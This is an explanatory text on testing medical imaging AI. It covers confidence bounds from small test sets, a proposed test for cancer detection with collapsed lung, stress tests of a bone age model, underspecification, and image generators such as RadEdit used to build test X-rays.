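Suppose a detector passes on every one of n cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Cases, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
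|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger sets, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer. Four successes out of four are weak evidence of reliability, because a detector that fails on half of such patients would get that result about once in 16 tries.

Ordinary sampling rarely produces 59 cases of a rare condition. Among 5,722 consecutive X-rays in Sheffield, Maiter and colleagues counted four cancers with a collapsed lung that the software had missed, or one in every 1,430. At that rate, a sample of 250 X-rays, like Trillium's ordinary group, has an 84% chance of containing none. Collecting 59 would take about 84,000 X-rays, which is more than two years of X-rays for a hospital group the size of Trillium. If the software also found as many such cancers as it missed, 42,000 would be enough.

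Searching for the cases directly is much faster. *Comparison of different registration landmarks for MRI‐CT fusion in radiotherapy*, from a hospital in Zhengzhou, China, includes 55 lung cancer patients with a collapsed lobe, selected within 33 months. All had advanced cancer and were in fairly good general condition, so the hospital probably saw others who did not qualify.

Requiring no failures would be too strict, though. A detector that fails on only 1% of such patients would still have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 cases. The radiologists in Sheffield reported 80% of the visible cancers, so they would fail such a test too. A usable rule allows some errors, as long as the result rules out an unacceptable failure rate.

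### A unit test for collapsed lung

The following test is for a cancer detector that marks the location of a suspected tumour. The group sizes and limits are invented. The test has four groups of X-rays, covering both conditions called collapsed lung, each with and without a tumour. Each group has 60 X-rays from different patients.

| Group | How the hospital knows the truth | Required output |
|---|---|---|
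| Lobar collapse with a tumour | A biopsy confirmed cancer, and a camera examination showed it blocking the airway | A cancer flag, with the mark on the collapsed lobe or the root of that lung |
| Lobar collapse without a tumour | An examination found another cause, the lobe re-expanded, and no cancer appeared within a year | A cancer flag or a label of collapse |
| Pneumothorax with a tumour | A biopsy confirmed cancer, and two radiologists can see it on the X-ray | A cancer flag, with the mark on the tumour |
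| Pneumothorax without a tumour | CT showed no tumour, and none appeared within a year | No cancer flag |

The detector passes if it makes at most six errors in each group at the threshold the hospital will use. This error limit is written down before anyone runs the test.

Allowing at most six errors in a group of 60 X-rays rules out a true error rate of 20% or more at 95% confidence. A 20% error rate means a sensitivity of 80%, the same as the Sheffield radiologists'. A detector that is right 95% of the time has a 97% chance of passing any one group and, if errors in the groups are unrelated, an 89% chance of passing all four. Smaller groups would fail good detectors more often. With 40 X-rays per group, the limit would have to be three errors to rule out the same error rate, and the same detector would fail at least one group 45% of the time.

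In the second group, flagging cancer is the right response even when the patient turns out to have a mucus plug instead of a tumour, because any collapsed lobe in an adult is a reason to look for one. The error that matters in this group is reporting nothing. *AI-Driven Tools in Modern Software Quality Assurance* (2025) lists inputs with several valid outputs among the general difficulties of testing AI.

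In the first group, a label of collapse alone doesn't count because it could leave the cancer undiagnosed, as with the Golden S X-ray in Sheffield. A hospital could accept the label if it sends every adult with a reported lobar collapse for CT.

A detector that flagged every X-ray would pass the first three groups, so the fourth is needed to reveal that fault. The hospital should select patients so that half of each pneumothorax group has a chest drain. If the errors are concentrated in patients with drains, the drain is a likely cause. The hospital also needs a sample of ordinary X-rays, because a detector could pass all four groups and still mark nipples and rib ends as abnormal in other patients.

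The collapse groups should cover all five lobes, since collapse looks different in each. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)* explains that a collapsed right lower lobe forms a triangle low down beside the spine and, unlike a collapsed right middle lobe, leaves the right border of the heart visible. Sixty cases allow 12 per lobe, which is too few to set a pass rule for each lobe, because a detector that gets all 12 right could still have a 22% failure rate. But if a detector makes six errors and four or more involve the same lobe, a radiologist should look at the images. Chance alone would produce such a cluster about 6% of the time.

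Finding the patients is the hard part. In Zhengzhou only 6 of the 55 tumours were in the right middle lobe, so collecting 12 there would have taken over five years. Several hospitals could pool their cases. *The missing hilum* lists general anaesthesia and long bed rest among the risk factors for lung collapse, so surgical and intensive care wards are good places to look for collapse without a tumour. Many X-rays from these wards will be bedside films of patients lying down, which the hospital should leave out if the product accepts only upright films. Tumours with a pneumothorax are easiest to find after needle biopsies, which sometimes puncture the lung.

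A simple error count treats every error as equally serious. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers should weigh failures by severity, since it is worse for a driverless car to misidentify a pedestrian than a can on the street. The hospital could add a few textbook images, such as the Golden S X-ray that three of the seven Sheffield devices missed, and fail any product that misses even one of them.

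### Unforeseen cases and tests that developers can train to

A test like this covers only what somebody thought of. The search terms that Sanayei and colleagues give as examples don't include "collapse", so their set might have missed the problem in Sheffield. They also had no data on ethnicity. They collected few normal X-rays of unusual kinds, so they left false alarms mostly unexamined. Published tests may not fill these gaps. For example, *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* covers only obvious, typical findings and leaves out pneumothorax and pneumomediastinum.

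This problem can be partly fixed. A broad category such as "critical findings" can expose a failure that nobody predicted, as it did with the pneumomediastinum. A structured list also helps people think of more tests. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used their matrix of abilities and test types wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many faults. Every serious miss in practice can also become a new test, so that the same fault doesn't return unnoticed in a later version. But none of these measures protects the first patient with an unforeseen condition.

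The other objection is that developers can train a model to pass the test. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) describes language models trained on test suites of this kind. Some learned degenerate solutions that passed the tests but performed catastrophically on ordinary text. An X-ray detector trained on 60 collapsed lobes might only learn to recognise those 60 images.

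Repeated use makes a test less reliable, even if nobody cheats. A detector with a true sensitivity of 80% has a 3% chance of passing one of the 60-case groups by luck. If a developer submits ten versions with that sensitivity and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 27%. Mahmood and colleagues quote the FDA as discouraging repeated use of the same test data for this reason.

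A hospital can keep its images private, limit the number of attempts, and replace some of the cases each year. Keeping the images private limits what it can share, and Sanayei and colleagues want hospitals to share their results so that developers can fix the faults. But the hospital can tell the developer that the product misses tumours behind collapsed lobes without handing over the X-rays. The developer then has to find its own examples to train on, and the hospital's 60 remain a fair test of whether the fix worked.

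## A bone age model tested with altered images

Collecting X-rays of a rare condition can take a hospital years, but making altered copies of ordinary X-rays takes minutes. A stress test measures how a model's performance changes when testers alter its images, or limit the test to certain patients, in a controlled way. Researchers at the University of Maryland stress-tested a model that estimates bone age, the maturity of a child's skeleton, from an X-ray of the hand. The model was about as accurate on X-rays from a new source as on those from its original source, but it made large errors when the researchers turned the images upside down.

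Doctors usually estimate a child's bone age by comparing an X-ray with an atlas of reference images, then check the estimate against the child's real age. According to *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*, delayed bone development may indicate poor nutrition or a hormone disorder, and advanced development may indicate early puberty.

### Errors on altered X-rays

The company 16Bit made the model, which won the 2017 bone age challenge of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). 16Bit trained it on 12,612 X-rays of children's left hands from two US hospitals (Yi, Arun and colleagues, 2021, *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*). The model estimates bone age from an X-ray and the child's sex. Because the output is a number, testers measure the mean absolute error, the average gap in either direction between the model's estimate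 and the radiologists'. In the challenge, this error was 4.3 months.

The Maryland team tested the model on 1,425 X-rays from the challenge's data and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, a collection that was not in the model's training data. The mean error on the atlas images was 6.9 months, not significantly different from the error on the challenge images. By contrast, Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* cites a review in which 81% of algorithms lost some accuracy on outside images.

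The researchers then altered the X-rays in 21 ways. They rotated and flipped them, changed the brightness and contrast, swapped black and white, lowered the resolution, and added the letter that marks a left or right hand. *Stress-Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the full study published in 2024, reports that 15 of the 21 alterations significantly increased the error. However, each set had more than a thousand images, so a statistically significant increase can be too small to affect a child's care.

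The increase for upside-down X-rays was certainly large enough. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), which covers an early presentation of the results, reports that the average estimate fell from 135.2 to 97.8 months and the mean error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months. Because the mean error was larger than the 37-month fall in the average estimate, the model must have overestimated some children's bone age while underestimating others'. A hospital therefore couldn't fix the problem by adding three years to every estimate.

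In *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) also counted errors that would change a child's diagnosis. They called a child's development normal if the bone age was within two standard deviations of the real age, and delayed or advanced otherwise. If the standard deviation is 11 months, a child aged 135 months is normal with a bone age between 113 and 157 months. An estimate of 98 months would label a healthy child as delayed, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

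AuntMinnie reports "30% more" diagnosis-changing errors for upside-down X-rays. This probably means 30 more errors per 100 children, because such errors should be rare when the mean error is 6.9 months, and a 30% relative increase would add very few. The count covers only the atlas images because the challenge data did not include the children's real ages.

When Santomartino presented the results, a representative of 16Bit asked how often such images occur in practice. Santomartino replied that some of the alterations were extreme, but that rotated or oversaturated images are not uncommon. She added that milder alterations also affected diagnoses. A radiographer would probably notice an upside-down hand, and software could turn it the right way up before the model processes it. A slightly overexposed X-ray is more concerning because it can look acceptable.

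The researchers did not check the quality of every altered image, so they may have included some that a hospital would have rejected before they reached the model. But both collections were carefully curated, and everyday X-rays may be harder to read. The team tested the version of the model available in December 2021, which is no longer public. 16Bit has since moved to a paid product called Physis, and these figures don't measure its performance.

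### Elbows, flowers and cars

Yi and colleagues gave the 16Bit model 50 images from each of seven categories it was not built for: children's elbows, adult chests, street numbers, human faces, flowers, cars and houses. The model returned a bone age for all 350 images without a warning. Each took about 1.1 seconds, the same as a hand X-ray. Such a network will reject images that don't show a hand only if someone adds a step that checks for one.

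A mislabelled elbow X-ray could easily reach a bone age model, and the result might look believable. From elbow X-rays of 50 children with an average age of 10.3 years, the model estimated an average bone age of 5.2 years. It also estimated a bone age above five for 49 of 50 children whose chest X-rays came from a collection of patients aged one to five.

Another bone age product, BoneXpert, checks each image and rejects those outside its limits. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* reports that it rejects no more than 0.4% of images. The same paper shows that a rare large error has little effect on an average. If one child's error in the challenge's 200-image test set grew from four months to two years, the mean absolute error would rise by only 2.4%.

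### Equal scores and different models

The 16Bit tests covered one finished model. Another model trained on the same X-rays might have the same average error but fail on different images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test cases from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Training usually starts from partly random parameters, so repeating it can produce a different model. If the test cases can't distinguish these models, which one the developer gets depends on chance.

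D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days that person stays infectious. The early data determine only this growth rate, which is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs therefore fit the first weeks equally well, but in the standard equations about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

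Underspecification is a different problem from the chest drain shortcut. Relying on drains improves a model's score in training, so models trained in the same way should share that fault. Underspecification means that models which work differently can score equally well in training, so identically trained models can have different faults.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on two medical imaging systems intended for real use. The first detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. They trained ten copies on the same data, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 standard test photographs. A smaller test set produces more variation by chance, but rarely this much more (p = 0.007). The calibration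 of two of the copies was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one.

The second system identifies skin conditions. The researchers again trained ten copies and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. For each of four skin types, they tested whether accuracy varied between copies more than chance would explain, and found some evidence of this only for type IV (p = 0.03). Even if the copies don't really differ, four independent comparisons have about an 11% chance of producing at least one result this strong. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it is much weaker evidence than the retina experiment.

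The effect was clearest with everyday photographs. Fifty copies of one network averaged 75.9% accuracy on unaltered photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Testing on the pixelated images revealed differences between the copies that had not appeared on the unaltered ones.

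The results of a stress test therefore apply only to the exact version of the model tested. If a developer retrains the model on the same data and gets the same AUC, its behaviour on unusual images may still have changed. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (2026) describes this problem, called underspecification, as a central reason why models fail in new settings.

### Crash tests for radiology

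Eche, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, proposed making stress tests as standard in radiology as crash tests are in the car industry. They suggested either altering the images or splitting the test set into groups of patients. Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, used the second method to test the 2017 challenge winner. They found that the model performed well on outside images but had clinically significant biases related to the children's sex, age and sexual maturity. Rotating or brightening the images would not have revealed these biases unless the test set was also split into groups.

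The comparison with cars is useful but has limits. Crash tests follow set procedures, but nobody has settled what a stress test must include, as *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* points out. Cars of the same model are also nearly identical, so crashing one is a good guide to how the others would perform. The ten retina models came from the same training procedure, but testing one on the new camera would have been a less reliable guide to the other nine.

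The result of a test with altered images also depends on the measure used. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered chest X-rays and skin photographs in five ways, including changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness, at six levels of severity. In most cases the AUC barely changed, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold shifted. The shifts were larger in convolutional networks than in transformers, a newer type of network.

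The invented tumour detector was tested on 1,000 patients with a threshold of 60. If darker images lowered every score by 20 points, the patients' ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC. But sensitivity would fall from 80% to 50%, while specificity would rise from 90% to 98%. A hospital should therefore run stress tests at the threshold it will use.

### What simple alterations leave out

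Developers often train models on the same kinds of alterations that testers use. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a bone age network trained and tested with the same set of random alterations. The network's mean error was 5.6 months, compared with the 6.8 months the paper cites for the challenge winner. This is a real improvement if a hospital's X-rays vary in those ways. But because the test images resembled the training images, the result doesn't show how the network would handle variation its developers had not anticipated. Islam and colleagues found that training one convolutional network on altered images made it more robust specifically to those alterations.

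The severity of an alteration is also largely arbitrary. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (2022) uses 15 alterations at chosen strengths and acknowledges that some of the resulting images may never occur in routine practice. Islam and colleagues found that performance changed steadily in one direction as severity increased, so whether a model passes can depend on the maximum severity the tester chooses. A hospital could make the choice less arbitrary by measuring how much its own X-rays vary in angle and brightness and testing over that range.

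Simple alterations can't simulate some ordinary variations in X-rays. If a child's hand is tilted towards the X-ray beam, different bones overlap in the image, and rotating a flat picture can't reproduce that. Testing this requires real X-rays taken at an angle. Pape, Hirsch and Deffaa (2024) tested bone age software on such images in *Applicability and robustness of an artificial intelligence-based assessment for Greulich and Pyle* and found that it remained robust.

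These alterations don't add any disease or anatomy, which is their most important limit. A rotated X-ray of a healthy chest still shows a healthy chest, so a cancer detector could pass every rotation, brightness and contrast test and still miss a tumour behind a collapsed lobe. Splitting the test set doesn't help if it contains no such patients. Testers have to find real cases or use a generator to change the anatomy in the images. The 2026 study of rare growth disorders used real cases to test a bone age system called Deeplasia, and researchers compared the generator approach with simple alterations in 2026.

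Generators can also make unwanted changes to anatomy. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels outside the hand from 200 X-rays and preserve all anatomical details. They made three edited versions of each X-ray. Their own bone age model had a mean error of 6.3 months on the originals and 30.1 months on the edited images, where its estimates were 28.4 months too high on average. After a simple correction for this bias, the error was still 19.6 months.

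Matsuoka and colleagues describe the edits as restricted to areas outside the anatomy, but they had marked the whole image as editable, so only the written instruction restricted the generator. The generator changed the bones, in some cases making growth plates look fused, which is a sign of a more mature skeleton. A higher estimate may therefore be correct for the edited image, so the 30.1 months doesn't measure the bone age model's robustness. A radiologist has to check whether the original bone age is still correct after a generator edits an X-ray. Turning an X-ray upside down doesn't require this check because it doesn't change the child's bone age.

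## Edited and generated X-rays as test cases

Researchers use image generators to test a detector on rare cases without waiting for the right patients. A generator can remove a pneumothorax from a real X-ray, add a pacemaker, or redraw the image as if another manufacturer's machine had taken it. The result is a fair test only if the generator made the intended change and altered nothing else that matters.

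### How a diffusion model edits an X-ray

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *RadEdit*, describe an editor that they built at Microsoft for this purpose. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into real images in many steps:

noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, when the original is no longer visible. At a = 0.25, for example, the original is at half strength and the noise at 87%. The network receives the noisy image with a text description, such as a radiologist's summary, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate an X-ray, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step. The training set had 487,680 chest X-rays from three US collections: NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR,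 which comes from Boston.

To edit a real X-ray, RadEdit adds noise to it step by step and records the noise needed to recover the original. It then removes the noise, guided by a new text prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest. The recorded noise keeps the result close to the original.

At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the text (c) and once without it (u), and the program multiplies the difference by 15, using u + 15 × (c − u). If u is 0.10 and c is 0.12 at one point in the image, the program uses 0.40. Exaggerating the difference this much can remove a disease completely, but it could distort the rest of the chest. The user therefore supplies an edit mask, an outline of the area that the text should change, and the program exaggerates the difference only there.

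Editing requires a second mask because the generator has learned the same associations from hospital data that mislead classifiers. In the preprint *RadEdit* (2023), researchers used LANCE, an editing method without masks, to remove a pneumothorax, and the chest drain disappeared too. The edited image therefore could not be used to test whether a classifier relies on drains. RadEdit adds a second mask, called the keep mask, and restores the original content inside it after every step.

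Areas outside both masks can change slightly so the edges fit together. DiffEdit, another method, leaves everything outside its single mask unchanged. When the researchers used it to add a white area to a lung, it left a visible gap beside the heart.

### Three tests with RadEdit

Each test compares two models, one with a known gap in its training data and a control trained on more suitable data. If the edited images were poor enough to confuse any model, the control should fail too.

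The first test used a COVID-19 classifier. All the COVID-19 X-rays in its training data came from a collection called BIMCV and all the others came from MIMIC-CXR, so the classifier could separate them by hospital markings, such as the letter showing left or right. The researchers edited out the signs of COVID-19 and kept the markings. The control classifier was trained on BIMCV X-rays both with and without COVID-19.

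The pneumothorax test used CANDID-PTX, a collection where only 1% of X-rays show a drain without a pneumothorax. The edit mask covered the pneumothorax, and the keep mask covered the drain. The control model had learned to outline the pneumothorax as well as report it.

The last test compared two models that outline the lungs. One was trained on 911 X-rays of mostly healthy people, and the other, the control, on 169,206 X-rays with many kinds of abnormality. The researchers edited X-rays to add pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), a pacemaker or consolidation, each of which can hide part of the lung. They scored the outlines by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, scaled so that a perfect match scores 100.

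| Edit | Edited X-rays | Measure | Model with the gap, real → edited | Control, real → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 signs removed | 2,774 | Accuracy | 99.1% → 5.5% | 74.4% → 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | 629 | Accuracy | 93.3% → 17.9% | 93.7% → 81.7% |
| Oedema added | 787 | Dice | 97.4 → 93.8 | 95.5 → 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 744 | Dice | 97.4 → 85.0 | 95.5 → 87.3 |
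| Consolidation added | 1,577 | Dice | 97.4 → 85.9 | 95.5 → 88.1 |

The COVID-19 result is the clearest. The classifier still reported COVID-19 on 94.5% of the X-rays after editing removed the signs of it, while the control did about as well as before. Poor editing can't easily explain that difference.

The pneumothorax classifier gave a false alarm on 82% of the edited X-rays. The real test set had only 16 patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, so 13 errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 54% to 96%. Editing gave the researchers far more cases, but they don't report the classifier's results on the 16 real ones, which would have been a rough check on the edits. They attribute the control's 12-point drop to some remaining reliance on drains.

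The lung outlines are weaker evidence because adding a pacemaker also hurt the control, which lost 8.2 points, compared with 12.4 for the model with the gap. A pacemaker may make the lung harder for any model to outline, or the edits may have moved the lung's edge. A measure of the distance between outlines separated the two models better, rising by 43.7 for the model with the gap and by 17.9 for the control.

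RadEdit can test only for a failure that somebody already suspects, and it needs masks for every image. It can't test how an enlarged heart affects a model that outlines the lungs, because enlarging the heart would also change the correct lung outline. Structures that overlap on a flat X-ray are also hard to edit separately.

### Changing the scanner instead of the disease

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use a generator to ask what a patient's image would have looked like from a different scanner. Their method has three steps:

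1. An encoder network takes the image and its recorded attributes, such as the scanner's maker, and infers the latent variables. These are numbers that describe what the attributes don't explain, such as the patient's anatomy.
2. The researchers change one attribute, for example from Philips to another maker, IDC.
3. A decoder network builds a new image from the same latent variables and the new attribute.

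In a much simplified example with invented figures, an image's brightness is the scanner's contribution plus the patient's. If Philips machines contribute 30 and a Philips X-ray has a brightness of 37, the patient contributes 7. If IDC machines contribute 45, the same patient's X-ray would have a brightness of 52 on an IDC machine. The calculation needs images from both makers, since nobody could estimate the 45 without IDC images.

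The researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one maker's machines in PadChest, a large Spanish collection. They measured how performance changed on real X-rays from the other maker, and whether converted X-rays predicted that change. They matched the groups of real X-rays by patient age and the share of patients with pneumonia. Because identically trained models can fail differently, the researchers trained three copies of each of three network types on each maker's images, making 18 classifiers. For comparison, they altered the original X-rays in five simple ways, including changes to contrast, sharpness and blur, each at one fixed strength.

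They repeated the test for the patient's recorded sex, for scanner and sex together, and for mammograms. The mammography models graded breast density rather than detecting cancer.

The table compares predicted changes in performance with real ones. A correlation of 1 means that, plotted against each other, they fall exactly on a rising straight line. Kendall's tau is based on how often the predictions put each pair of results in the right order. It is 1 if they always do, and 0 if they are right as often as wrong.

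| What changed | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Kendall's tau, generated images | Direction predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammography | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | 96% |

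Classifiers trained on IDC images did much worse on Philips images, and the simple alterations consistently underestimated the drop. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images, as the generated images, unlike the simple alterations, had predicted.

The 0.93 is less useful for choosing between classifiers than it looks, because it pools nine classifiers tested on Philips images with nine tested on IDC images. Of the 153 possible pairs of classifiers, 81 have one from each group. If the two groups' results always changed in opposite directions, a method that predicted only the direction and ordered the classifiers within each group at random would have a Kendall's tau of about 0.53. The actual tau was 0.49. The test therefore predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but there is little sign that it predicted which classifier would handle the change best. For recorded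 sex, and for both changes together, tau is too high to be explained this way, so the generated images did help to rank the classifiers there.

In mammography, tests on generated images underestimated how far performance fell, particularly on the Senograph 2000D scanner. For that scanner, the predicted AUC was off by 0.031 on average, hardly better than the 0.033 for the best simple alteration. A hospital could treat such a result as a warning that a model will perform worse on a new scanner, but not as an estimate of how much worse.

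The generator had been trained on images from the target scanners, but not on pneumonia or density labels or on the patients in the test. The method is still useful, because a hospital with a new scanner may have thousands of unlabelled images from it long before it has enough confirmed diagnoses. But the method changed only scanner and recorded sex, so the results don't show that a generator can simulate a disease it has never seen. Stammel and colleagues rule out predictions for "arbitrary unseen deployment conditions".

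The method also depends on the researchers knowing what influences the image. If one manufacturer's scanners mostly imaged sicker patients, the generator could treat signs of illness as part of the scanner's style.

### Whether a generator shares the classifier's gaps

Researchers generate images because real ones are scarce, but the generator also learns from real images. If its training data contain few collapsed lobes, it may draw them badly or draw only typical examples. A classifier trained on similar data could then pass the test and still fail on real patients' X-rays.

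This circularity matters more for some edits than for others. X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax are rare in CANDID-PTX, but drains and normal lungs are both common in the generator's training data. RadEdit only has to combine them, and the keep mask stops it from reproducing the usual association between drains and pneumothorax. Generating a rare disease is harder because the training data may lack information about how the disease looks, which a mask can't supply.

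One reply to the objection is to compare results on generated and real images, as Stammel and colleagues did. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) reports another such comparison, using two models with a known bias. The researchers worked out how strongly each of eight patient attributes, such as age and body fat, predicted the models' errors. The results on real and generated images had a correlation of 0.993 for one model and 0.919 for the other. However, the researchers had built the bias in themselves, so they knew which attributes the generator had to reproduce. Someone testing for an unknown gap would not know which attributes to check.

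There is also direct evidence that generators carry over associations from their training data. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an editor that adds a disease from a text prompt without masks, using a generator trained on MIMIC-CXR. A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 of its X-rays without seeing the prompts and judged 93% realistic. When prompted, the editor added a lung mass in 99% of cases, but lung nodules in only 70%.

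It also enlarged hearts without being instructed to. This happened in 92% of X-rays with added oedema, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes oedema. But it happened in 35% to 50% of X-rays for each of the other conditions too, including hernia. A realistic image can therefore contain an extra disease that is missing from the test's label.

Cooke and colleagues ran existing chest X-ray models on images with one disease added and found that the scores for all the other diseases changed too. They took this as a sign of shortcuts. But a higher score for an enlarged heart may often have been correct, in which case it isn't evidence of a shortcut. They also warn that edits may contain changes too subtle for a human reader to see.

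The same problem arises when researchers change a patient's apparent age or sex. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) make 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages, and count how often a classifier's answer changes. An ordinary detector of fluid around the lungs changed its answer in about 14% of versions. The count requires no disease labels, but it includes any answer that changed because the generator altered the fluid itself. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the method alongside checks of the generator and tests on outside data.

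### Independent checks of RadEdit

Cooke and colleagues criticise earlier image-editing programs, including RadEdit, for lacking a review by radiologists. Microsoft's *Model card for RadEdit* describes the clinical input as "not exhaustive" and restricts the program to research.

Afaq and Raza (2026), who are outside Microsoft, have since tested RadEdit in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*. Two readers judged 240 of its edits without knowing which program had made them. They accepted 197 (82.1%) as valid. The requested change was present in 92.1% of the edits, and 7.1% had an unintended change. This evidence is useful but limited, because Afaq and Raza were testing a rival editor of their own, used only MIMIC-CXR images and don't state the readers' qualifications.

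Failed edits can lower a classifier's accuracy on the pneumothorax test even when its answers are correct. If RadEdit left a visible pneumothorax in 8% of the images, a perfect classifier would report it in those images and lose 8 points of accuracy. That could account for much of the control classifier's drop from 93.7% to 81.7%, but no plausible rate of failed edits would explain the other classifier's fall to 17.9%. RadEdit's quality filter, which discards an edit if the change in the image doesn't match the change in the text, may have removed some of the failed edits.

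### What a generated collapsed lung would need

Microsoft's *Stress-testing biomedical vision models with RadEdit* explains pneumothorax as "collapsed lung" and claims that RadEdit reduces the need to collect more test data. The claim is reasonable for pneumothorax with a drain, but RadEdit's tests did not include lobar collapse.

Lobar collapse is much harder to generate, because the generator would also have to move the structures around the lobe, and RadEdit tries to keep anatomy in place. RadEdit's training labels include atelectasis, but that word also covers the thin bands and small patches that made up most of the atelectasis on the CT scans in Ankara, so a request for "atelectasis" might produce one of those instead of a collapsed lobe. With Afaq and Raza's own editor, atelectasis had the lowest share of valid edits among six findings, at 90.1% when adding it and 87.5% when removing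 it.

A more basic difficulty is that generated X-rays lack a reference standard. A biopsy can confirm a real patient's tumour, but a generated tumour exists only in the prompt. If the collapsed lobe hides the tumour completely, the image may look the same as one of a lobe blocked by mucus. A generated X-ray can therefore test whether a detector responds to the collapse, by flagging cancer or reporting a collapsed lobe, but not whether it recognises a hidden tumour.

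Even for that narrower purpose, the images would have to follow anatomical rules. In *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, FDA researchers Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) show generated chest X-rays with pacemakers and tubes in impossible places, and warn that the usual measures of image quality can miss such faults. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) have since turned the approach into software in *Beyond Fidelity*. One of its measures is the constraint violation rate, the share of generated images that break at least one rule. For a collapsed right lower lobe, the rules might require a triangle beside the spine, a raised diaphragm on that side and a visible right heart border. Kahaki and colleagues intend the scores to inform expert judgement, not replace it.

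Chest radiologists should therefore read the generated X-rays mixed with real ones, without knowing which are which. They should name the collapsed lobe and list any other abnormalities, since asking only whether the images look real would not have revealed the enlarged hearts.

The hospital also needs a control for the editing itself. According to the model card, the program's image compression can leave traces that distinguish generated images from real ones, and these traces might affect a detector's score. The hospital can check for this by passing each X-ray through the editor without requesting a change and seeing whether the score stays about the same.

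The most important test would compare the generated X-rays with real collapsed lobes that neither the generator nor the detector had trained on. Several detectors should each miss about the same share of real and generated cases, and the misses should mostly involve the same lobes. This comparison requires a fair number of real patients. If a detector missed 12 of 60 real cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 32%, so the comparison would reveal only a large mismatch. If the results matched, the hospital could then use generated X-rays to vary the patient's size, the scanner or the other diseases present without finding a new patient for every combination.

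Edited and generated X-rays don't count as new patients. A thousand edited versions of ten chest X-rays still show only ten people's anatomy, and a generator that always draws a collapsed lung the same way adds little variety. If a detector passes all thousand, the hospital can't conclude that its failure rate is below 0.3%, because the usual calculation behind that figure assumes a thousand independent cases.

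## A scenario analysis of a hip fracture detector

Scenario analysis is a structured way to decide which situations a test should cover, whether the test uses real, altered or generated X-rays. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues applied it to a hip fracture detector developed in Adelaide, Australia. The detector was more accurate than any doctor they compared it with, but it missed a quarter of the fractures in a set of X-rays from California and was wrong about three of six patients with abnormal bones.

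### The detector compared with radiologists

The detector is a convolutional neural network trained on 45,786 X-rays of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. The developers left out hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the hospital's hip images, because they considered fractures in these hips a distinct kind of injury. According to AuntMinnie, a later model from Singapore detects fractures even in patients with implants.

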